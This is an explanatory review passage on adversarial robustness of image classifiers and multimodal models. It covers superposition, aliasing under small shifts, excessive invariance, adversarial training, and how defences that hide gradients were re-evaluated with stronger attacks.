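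Shi and colleagues point out that this control changes the network's width instead of separating the features at a fixed width. A further test partly addresses this concern by fixing the width at two numbers. Robust accuracy fell from 75.8% with four classes to 11.1% with eight. The number of classes can't be the whole reason for the drop, because a network with ten classes and a width of five numbers reached 87.2%.

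### Attacks on image classifiers

Real classifiers have many layers between the pixels and the class directions. To see whether the overlaps still shaped attacks, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 numbers just before the logits. They used input gradients to measure how strongly the perturbation in each successful attack pushed each class's logit, then compared these pushes with those predicted from the overlaps, w_c · (w_t − w_s). They left out the source and target classes because the measured and predicted pushes for those classes would have agreed by construction.

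In one example, a perturbation that changed a truck's label to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The average correlation between the measured and predicted pushes was 0.89 with a bottleneck of two numbers, 0.81 with three, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. A ResNet-50 and a third kind of network, MLP-Mixer, showed the same trend.

The bottleneck explains part of this trend. When all ten logits depend on the same two numbers, any perturbation that moves an image of a truck towards "car" also largely determines how the other eight logits change. A high correlation in this case shows that perturbations also affect other classes, but it is weaker evidence that these side effects make the network fragile.

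Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, can also push class directions into a smaller space without anyone inserting a bottleneck. The researchers trained transformers whose last layer had 384 numbers and increased the penalty. With a weak penalty, 29 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the layer's activity, and the correlation was 0.14. With the strongest penalty, six directions accounted for the same share, and the correlation was 0.79.

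Networks trained from different starting weights learned similar overlaps on CIFAR-10, with classes such as cat and dog close together. This seems to happen because the networks confuse the same classes. When the researchers started from a transformer trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run. So overlaps in the last layer may explain transfer less well for networks that rarely confuse the classes.

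### How much of the fragility superposition explains

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They list six known facts that it could explain, including transfer between networks and the loss of ordinary accuracy under adversarial training. Accuracy would fall because the network stores fewer features and so has fewer to use in classifying images. They also apply the idea to the relabelling experiment, in which a network learned to recognise real frogs from perturbed images of dogs. On their account, the perturbations consist of useful features in interfering combinations, so another network can learn from them. They did not test this explanation, and other theories already account for several of the same facts.

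Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and the toy networks support that. Superposition can't be necessary, because Goodfellow and colleagues' simple classifier of 3s and 7s has no stored features that could overlap, yet it is also fragile.

If superposition were the main cause in real networks, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. If pᵢ is dictionary entry i's share of the total activity, the effective number is

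F = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …)

Four equally active entries give F = 4, but if one entry has 97% of the activity and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. In smaller networks, it tended to increase the number when the task was easy or the network was wide, and to reduce it when the task was hard or the network was narrow. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features.

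This may not contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result, because they used ImageNet, a much harder task for that kind of network. The two studies also measured different things. Reconstruction error can be low whether a layer uses many features or few, and counting effective features doesn't measure how much their directions overlap. Bereska and colleagues also caution that their counts depend on the autoencoder's quality and settings, so only counts made under the same settings can be meaningfully compared.

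Overlap may also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts. They found that when features are correlated, as they are in real data, interference isn't always noise for the network to filter out. The networks grouped words with related meanings instead of spreading all the directions as far apart as possible. Removing such overlaps might harm a network's performance more than the toy models with independent features suggest.

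The bottleneck experiment is the closest to a direct test in image classifiers, and its result doesn't support superposition as the main cause of fragile labels, at least in the last layer. Widening the bottleneck from two numbers to ten reduced the average size of the overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Yet robust accuracy at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Attacks changed about 80% of the network's correct labels with the narrow bottleneck and about 85% with the wide one.

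Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the vulnerability isn't a side effect of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures did improve with the wider bottleneck. But the figures also show that removing most of the overlap between class directions left the networks about as fragile as before. The earlier layers, whose features nobody had identified, may also contain plenty of overlap, and an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the picture.

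To settle the question, researchers would have to change how much features overlap throughout a real network while keeping its size, data and training the same, and no one has yet found a way to do this. One possible approach is to force features towards perpendicular directions during training. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that reducing interference in language models made it easier to change one feature without disturbing others, but leaves open whether it would also make networks harder to attack.

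## Labels that change with an ordinary small shift, and labels that stay when the image has changed

Most of the damaging perturbations described so far came from a search, usually along the input gradient. But a label can also flip without one, for example when a camera moves slightly or someone crops a photograph one pixel further to the left. One cause is the design of the networks, most of which discard positions as they process a picture.

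### What a one-pixel shift does to a layer

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so if the picture moves one pixel to the right, the layer's output should move with it. Many networks end by averaging each feature's values over all positions, and apart from edge effects, that average should not depend on where the object is. But to save computation, networks also subsample between layers, keeping only every second position.

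Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows the effect on a strip of eight pixels:

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max pooling, a common way to shrink a layer, keeps the larger value of each pair, so the strip 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the strip moves one pixel to the left and the value pushed off one end reappears at the other, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the pooled output is 1, 1, 1, 1. The shift has changed the output from striped to uniform and doubled its average from 0.5 to 1.

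Max pooling combines two operations. It takes the larger value of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, and then keeps every second result. For the original strip, the first operation gives

0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1

This list moves with the strip, so the first operation causes no problem. The second does because a one-pixel shift determines whether the layer keeps the odd-numbered positions, which hold 0, 1, 0, 1, or the even-numbered ones, which hold 1, 1, 1, 1.

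Under the sampling theorem, such thinning is safe if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. If a layer keeps every second position, its activity should therefore contain nothing that repeats faster than every four positions. The list above breaks this rule because part of its variation alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 from one position to the next. Samples two positions apart always fall at the same point in this cycle, so the alternating part looks like a constant. It lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5 for one set of positions and raises it to 1 for the other. Engineers call this aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards.

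The standard remedy is to blur before subsampling. For example, replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour cancels the alternating component exactly. The layer then keeps 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it, and both lists average 0.75.

Zhang added blurring to several standard networks and retrained them on ImageNet. Without blurring, ResNet-50 gave two randomly shifted copies of a photograph the same label 89.2% of the time. With the strongest blur tested, it did so 91.3% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring removes detail. The change adds little computation, but about four-fifths of the disagreements remained.

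### Why blurring and varied training images only partly help

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explained why blurring is not enough. Blurring once would be enough in a purely linear system, but functions such as ReLU can create new fine detail after the blur. In their example, the input is a row of zeros containing a single 1, which is then shifted by one position. Blurring with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 in one case and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the other. Both lists add up to 8, so their averages match. But if the next unit responds only to values above 5, its output is zero everywhere in the first case and positive at the 6 in the second.

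Each additional subsampling step reduces the share of shifts that are guaranteed to leave the result unchanged. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the steps together keep one position in 60 along each side, so the guarantee covers only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

The researchers gave 1,000 ImageNet photographs to six networks. Moving an ordinary crop diagonally by one pixel changed the label about 5–14% of the time, depending on the network. They also shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a larger black background, and then moved or enlarged it by one pixel. In some of these tests the label changed almost 30% of the time. The researchers made the same kind of change to every picture and did not look for the change most likely to alter the label.

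Standard training uses random crops, so the network processes each photograph at many positions, but Azulay and Weiss found that networks become stable mainly for pictures that resemble the training images. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet appear in close-up, with the face in the middle. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of test pictures that closely resembled training pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical pictures up to 30% of the time, even with ordinary crops. Networks with added blurring showed the same pattern, with a rate of up to 20% for the least typical pictures.

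A network with no subsampling gave the small pictures in CIFAR-10 the same label wherever they were placed, and was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling. Removing subsampling takes too much computation to be practical for large photographs.

### Rotations and neighbouring video frames

Larger movements reduce accuracy more. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and moved them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. A person would notice many of these changes but still give the picture the same label. For each picture, the researchers tried a grid of 775 combinations of angle and position. The table gives the percentage of pictures labelled correctly. "Pixel-robust" networks had adversarial training against small ℓ∞ changes.

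| Network and pictures | Unmoved | One random movement | Worst of 10 random movements | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Pixel-robust, MNIST | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| Pixel-robust, CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

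Trying ten random combinations of angle and position was enough to bring accuracy on ImageNet below half. Following the gradient of the loss with respect to angle and position worked worse, leaving accuracy at 63.1%. As a picture turns, the loss rises and falls many times, so a gradient search gets stuck on a low peak. By contrast, gradient methods are very effective for pixel attacks.

Resistance to small pixel changes gave little or no protection against movement, and on MNIST it greatly reduced worst-case accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues also ruled out the simplest explanation, that rotation pushes part of the object out of the frame. When they added a black border so that nothing was lost, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.4%.

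Rotating a picture by computer is still an artificial edit, but video provides natural variation between consecutive frames that often look almost identical. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and paired it with up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers checked the pairs and removed about a fifth of them because the object had moved too far, the view had blurred or the label was wrong.

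They tested 45 classifiers on the remaining frames and counted a set as correct only if the classifier labelled every frame in it correctly. The median drop from accuracy on the central frame alone was 16 percentage points on one collection of videos and 10 on the other. Even the most accurate classifiers lost 14 and 8 points. Since one error among about 20 frames is enough to fail a set, the drop for a randomly chosen neighbouring frame would be smaller.

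Training on noisy, blurred or compressed pictures didn't reduce the drop, which suggests that video compression doesn't explain these errors. Further training on video frames raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the first collection from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the drop stayed at 15 points, so the network's labels were no more consistent from frame to frame.

### Newer networks

These older experiments all used convolutional networks. Vision transformers cut the picture into square patches before processing it, and nothing in that design makes them steadier. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a shift of one pixel changes the contents of every patch. Cutting the picture into patches is mathematically the same as running a convolution that keeps only one position in 16 along each side. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a separate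 source of aliasing and averages a fixed network's predictions over several placements of the grid.

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) measured the effect on XCiT-Small, a transformer that begins with a few convolutional layers. The model labelled 82.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when a picture counted as correct only if the model labelled it correctly at every shift of up to six pixels.

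They then rebuilt the network to remove the aliasing. The new version filters out fine detail before each subsampling step. It also raises the resolution before each nonlinear function and filters again afterwards, which removes most of the new detail that had limited the earlier remedy. Ordinary attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different patches, is also sensitive to shifts, but XCiT uses a variant that is not. The rebuilt network was 81.8% accurate, and 81.3% accurate at the worst shift.

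A network can therefore be accurate without this instability. Training the rebuilt network took more computation, 487 hours instead of 69 on the same eight graphics processors. The shifts in this test wrapped pixels around from one edge of the image to the other, but the rebuilt network was also the most stable of those compared when the researchers simulated a real camera movement.

Multimodal models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", but when the picture was shifted two pixels to the left, it answered "no". The probability of "yes" changed a great deal, so the answer did not change merely because "yes" and "no" had been almost equally likely.

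The researchers then gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 560 questions about photographs and moved each picture sideways by up to 16 pixels. A single shift changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. At least one of the shifts changed the answer for 19% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. Both models are far behind the leading models of late 2026, so the figures don't show how stable the newer ones are.

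In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Wani, Suglia and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Shifting the picture changed the answer at least once for 16.8% of the pictures. The share rose to 37.6% when the researchers also counted cropping, scaling, rotation and text placed over the picture. Text is a different kind of disturbance because the model may read it as an instruction.

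Shifts changed 694 answers from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Average accuracy therefore barely changed, so reporting only accuracy would hide most of the instability. Larger models in the study were more accurate but no more stable.

### Pictures that change while the label stays

Max pooling also causes the reverse problem, because it can give different strips the same output. It turns both 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 into 0, 1, 0, 1, so no later layer can tell them apart. Researchers use the term "model metamers" for different inputs that produce the same activity in a network, after the vision science term for different mixtures of light that look the same colour.

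A classifier has to ignore some differences between images, since photographs of many different pandas should all get the label "panda". It is excessively invariant when it keeps the same label for a picture that has changed so much that a person would label it differently. A network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 logits has at least 149,528 independent directions in which a very small change leaves every logit the same, to a first-order approximation. Many such changes could add up to a large one that keeps the same label, but the count doesn't show what picture would result or whether a person would still recognise it.

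Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for such pictures by reversing the usual rule for attacks. Instead of keeping the change small and requiring a new label, the search requires the same label and a large change:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε, with x′ labelled the same as x

Each step lowers the loss for the correct label. If the result lies closer to the original than ε, the method moves it out to that distance. The largest ε on CIFAR-10 was 16, which is 32 times the usual Euclidean limit. Spread evenly, a change of that size would shift each value by about 74 brightness steps.

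The attacked network, a ResNet-18, still assigned the original label with almost 100% confidence. Borji estimated how recognisable the pictures still were by testing a separately trained network, VGG-11, and five people on them. As a control, he also tested VGG-11 on pictures with random noise of the same Euclidean length.

| Length of the change | ResNet-18 (attacked) | VGG-11 | VGG-11, random noise | Five people |
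|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% |

The 100% figures are partly a result of selection, because the study kept only pictures whose label had stayed the same. But the search succeeded almost every time, so few pictures were excluded. The human figures are much less certain. The 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 25%. Participants mostly chose "cannot tell" for these pictures, which supports the conclusion that the pictures were unrecognisable, but five people are too few to establish the exact size of the gap.

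VGG-11 is also an imperfect substitute for a person. At the largest size, it still recognised almost half of the pictures, while people recognised hardly any. The random noise harmed VGG-11 more than the computed change did, so the computed change had preserved something that a second network could use. People's results did not clearly differ between the two conditions.

Each step of the search lowers the loss for the correct label, so it can add patterns that ResNet-18 associates with "frog" while the visible frog turns into coloured noise. The label may persist because the network responds to these new patterns, as it does when an ordinary adversarial perturbation changes a label, so the pictures don't show that the network ignores the loss of the object. A cleaner test of excessive invariance would remove the frog without adding patterns that favour the "frog" label. The experiment does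 show that a confident, correct label is no evidence that the picture still contains anything a person could recognise.

The added patterns are also largely specific to one network. In a test on ten ImageNet categories, with changes of length about 61, VGG-16 kept the original label for only about 10% of the pictures computed for ResNet-152. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as easy to attack in this way as an ordinary one.

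### Why no pixel budget fits both errors

A network can thus give different labels to two pictures that people consider the same, and it can also miss a change that people think makes a different picture. Making the network less sensitive to every change of a given size can't fix both errors, because pixel distance doesn't match what people mean by "the same picture".

The conflict is easy to show with handwritten digits. If a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall, moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels from paper to ink and another 20 from ink to paper. This change has a Euclidean length of √40, or about 6.3. If nine pixels of ink are enough to close the open top of a 4 and make it a 9, that change has a length of only √9 = 3.

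A network that kept its label under every change of length up to 3 would have to keep calling the new 9 a 4, and it could still mislabel the shifted 1. Raising the limit to 6.3 would cover the shift, but the network would then have to ignore many more edits that turn one digit into another. A limit below 3 would allow the network to recognise the new 9, but the network would no longer have to keep its label when all 784 pixels change by 0.11 of the brightness range. That faint change also has a length of about 3, and it leaves the digit easy to read.

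## What training on perturbed images repairs, and what it leaves

A network can learn to keep its label unchanged when an image is altered within a chosen pixel budget, although no single budget covers every change that a person would ignore. Adversarial training is the most successful way to teach this. It also tests the explanations given so far, because it changes what the network learns but not the photographs or the number of pixels.

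### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as those that change no value by more than 8/255, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for FGSM. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation in S can change its label, including perturbations from attacks that nobody has invented yet. In practice, training approximates this maximum with PGD.

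In their CIFAR-10 experiments, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and move each one to a random point within eight brightness steps of the original.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps, each of two brightness steps, to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the weight adjustment as

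θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ)

where N is the number of images in the batch, η sets the size of the adjustment, and δᵢ* is the perturbation that PGD found for image i.

The formula treats δᵢ* as fixed, although the most damaging perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. At the maximum, no small change to δ within the limit can raise the loss to first order, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. ReLU networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Even so, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

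Training with the one-step FGSM instead of PGD would save most of the computation, but at large perturbation budgets the network learned to resist only the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Their best CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD labelled 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. With ordinary training, the same design labelled 95.2% of ordinary pictures correctly.

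In the same experiments, perturbations made for an ordinarily trained copy of the network hardly affected the robust one, which still labelled 86.0% of the pictures correctly. Perturbations made for a second robust copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%. We would expect this difference if Ilyas and colleagues are right about the cause of fragility, because perturbations made for an ordinary network would then mostly change faint patterns that a robust network has stopped using.

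Network size mattered too. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small digit classifiers against PGD, the networks gave every digit the same label, although networks of that size could learn to classify ordinary digits. A decision boundary that stays some distance from every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. The result agrees in direction with Bubeck and Sellke's law that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it.

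### Why the gradients become readable

The input gradient of an ordinary network usually looks like noise, but in an adversarially trained network it often shows edges and shapes that a person can connect with the category. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described this effect in 2018.

A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, shows why. By the sign rule, an attacker can lower the score in favour of the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training has to make what remains large:

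y(w · x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Every weight adds to the second part on every image. If the values vary independently within each class, a weight helps only when the value it multiplies favours the correct label by more than ε on average.

In the earlier two-value example, value B favoured the correct label by only 0.05, while an attacker could move it by 0.1. Any weight on B therefore does more harm than good under attack, and adversarial training sets that weight to zero. A linear classifier's input gradient is its list of weights, so the gradient, which B used to dominate, now has a nonzero entry only for the large value A. Ignoring the faint but informative value B makes the gradient clearer and the classifier far more accurate under attack, but it also loses some ordinary accuracy.

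The same argument holds to a first approximation for a deep network. If each pixel can change by at most a small ε, the worst loss is about L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so training reduces every slope that doesn't improve the predictions enough to offset the increase in worst-case loss. The slopes that remain tend to belong to patterns too large for such changes to erase, which people can usually see. Adversarial training can also reduce superposition in at least some networks, which would remove some of the sensitivity to unrelated features.

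Readable gradients are one link between robust networks and human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which images optimised to change a robust network's output also affected people's judgements or activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. Its own results, however, show that robust networks and people still disagree about many images. A network with readable gradients is also not necessarily robust, as a prominent defence from 2024 showed.

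### Defences that hide the gradient

Mądry and colleagues give an example of how far a weak attack can overstate robustness. An earlier paper, which used the FGSM attack, had reported 70% accuracy when every pixel could change by up to 0.7 of the brightness range. But a limit of just over 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label identical pictures correctly 70% of the time when there are many categories. FGSM had therefore missed perturbations that certainly existed.

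Gradient attacks can also miss adversarial images when a defence removes the gradient that the attacks rely on. Suppose a program rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels before passing the picture to an ordinary network. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to a pixel has no effect on the rounded value, so every slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the network itself is as fragile as before, and a change large enough to cross a rounding threshold still reaches it.

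Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which this happens:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because of an operation such as rounding or because of numerical errors. The researchers ran the operation normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing slopes.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run, because the defence adds randomness. Averaging over many runs recovers a useful direction.
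- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to almost nothing or become enormous, because the computation passes through a very long chain of stages. Rewriting the problem in different variables avoids the chain.

They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on one of these effects, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training did not rely on hidden gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

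Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. A many-step attack should never do worse than a one-step attack, and random guessing should not find errors that a gradient search missed. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed. These signs are worth checking even when a defence has no rounding or randomness, because *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable models.

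For this reason, Croce and colleagues accept into RobustBench only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying.

### A defence with readable perturbations

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a network robust without adversarial training. Their network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels a side down to 4, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. The constant small movements of the eye inspired this input scheme. The network also makes a separate prediction from each of several internal layers, because the researchers had noticed that when a perturbation makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers' activity stays mostly dog-like.

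A rule called CrossMax then combines these predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or category can dominate. For each category, it then ranks the layers' scores and keeps one near the top, but not the highest. A large error in one layer should therefore not be enough to determine the label.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, both at 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, well above the best results then known. Perturbations designed to fool the network also looked like the category they targeted. The researchers hypothesized that models whose adversarial perturbations look meaningful to people will also be robust.

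Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the released code and found that the gradients were hidden. The random noise made the loss rise and fall in sharp spikes as the picture changed. CrossMax added to the problem because the gradient for a category depends heavily on which layer supplies the chosen score, and a small change to the picture can cause a different layer to supply it.

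They also checked the original attack on a modified network in which every image was known to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
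| PGD computed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second one brought the figures down to 10.9% and 13.6%. The test used only 100 images, which gives a sampling error of about three percentage points, far less than the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. Fort found that an earlier version of the re-evaluation had allowed perturbations ten times too large, and these are the corrected results. They don't cover the adversarially trained model, whose weights and training code Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released.

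Some of the network's perturbations were still readable. One that changed "cat" to "dog" showed a recognisable dog, while others looked like noise. So a network can have readable gradients but very little robustness. The search method may partly explain this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that writing a perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions gives readable images even with ordinary pretrained classifiers. Readability can therefore come from the coarse patterns that the search favours, and it is weak evidence of which other perturbations would also change the label.

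Some other properties of an attack are also poor substitutes for its success rate. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Among adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy, the loss rose in similar ways and successive gradients agreed to a similar degree, but the number of steps before the label changed did distinguish the networks.

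### Robust accuracy and its price

The table gives figures from RobustBench's published lists, whose newest entries date from 2024. The attack is AutoAttack, but if someone finds a better attack, its lower figure replaces the AutoAttack result.

| Pictures and budget | Network and training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
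| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, leader | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An attacker can still change the label of about one in five of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the leading networks get right, and about one in four of the ImageNet photographs. Reznik and colleagues tested another version of Swin-L, a large transformer, on a sample of 1,000 photographs and found 79.7% ordinary and 62.3% robust accuracy at 4/255. RobustBench lists the same network slightly lower, at 78.92% and 59.56%. Sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points in the smaller test could account for much of the difference.

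The loss of ordinary accuracy is clearest when the design stays the same. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 12.5 percentage points. The leading robust networks lose much less, or nothing, compared with the ordinary networks in the table, but they are far larger, so that comparison understates the loss from adversarial training.

More training images help. In one 2020 study on the RobustBench list, adding extra images raised a WideResNet-70-16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 65.87%, and its ordinary accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. Part of the loss in ordinary accuracy therefore comes from having too few examples, not from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. A 2023 study reached 70.69% robust accuracy with the same design by using images from a diffusion model, though its training method may also have differed in other ways.

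Larger networks help too, as Mądry and colleagues had found. In another 2020 study, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50 had robust accuracies of 25%, 35% and 38% on ImageNet. These gains also count against the idea that high-dimensional geometry had already set the limit, because a limit that applies to every classifier would not change with more data or more weights.

Computing time grows with the number of PGD steps, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). With seven steps, each update needs eight gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation. The four ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained with three PGD steps, which takes about four times as much computation, and three of them were trained for 300 passes through the training set.

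Scaling up further may not bring robust accuracy to 100%. The study that produced the leading CIFAR-10 model trained large networks on large sets of synthetic images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises that study's finding that robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some of the perturbed images also fool people. The network's errors on those images are due to the size of the allowed perturbation rather than a fault in the network.

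### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network lost accuracy sharply soon after perturbations exceeded the maximum size used in training. Engstrom and colleagues found that resistance to pixel changes gives little protection against rotation.

In a more everyday example, Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average across the standard set of CIFAR-10 distortions. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where one adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 scored 36.1% on distorted photographs, below the 39.5% of a smaller,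 ordinary ResNet-50.

If training on one kind of change doesn't cover the others, a very large and varied collection of ordinary photographs might do better. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested them with visible changes of many kinds, including coloured masks laid over the picture, noise, blur and artistic renderings, and set no limit on the size of the change. Across the models, the share of correctly labelled pictures that the changes turned into errors followed

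share in % = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in data therefore lowers the predicted share by only about three percentage points. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, more than 18,000 times as many, lowers it from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. The two effects are hard to separate here because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

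Data quality also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, learned from a carefully selected dataset and failed on 10.3% of the pictures, slightly fewer than models trained on about 155 times as many images. These results do not measure resistance to the worst small perturbation, because the changes were visible and the researchers did not use gradients to find them.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures overlaid with masks. The networks learned to cope with masks in new shapes but not in new colours. This is the same limitation as with pixel budgets, even though the masks are easy to see.

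### Commercial multimodal models

In two studies from 2026, researchers showed perturbed images to commercial multimodal models whose weights they could not access. An attempt counted as a success if the model described a different scene that the researchers had chosen in advance, while the image still looked much like the original to a person.

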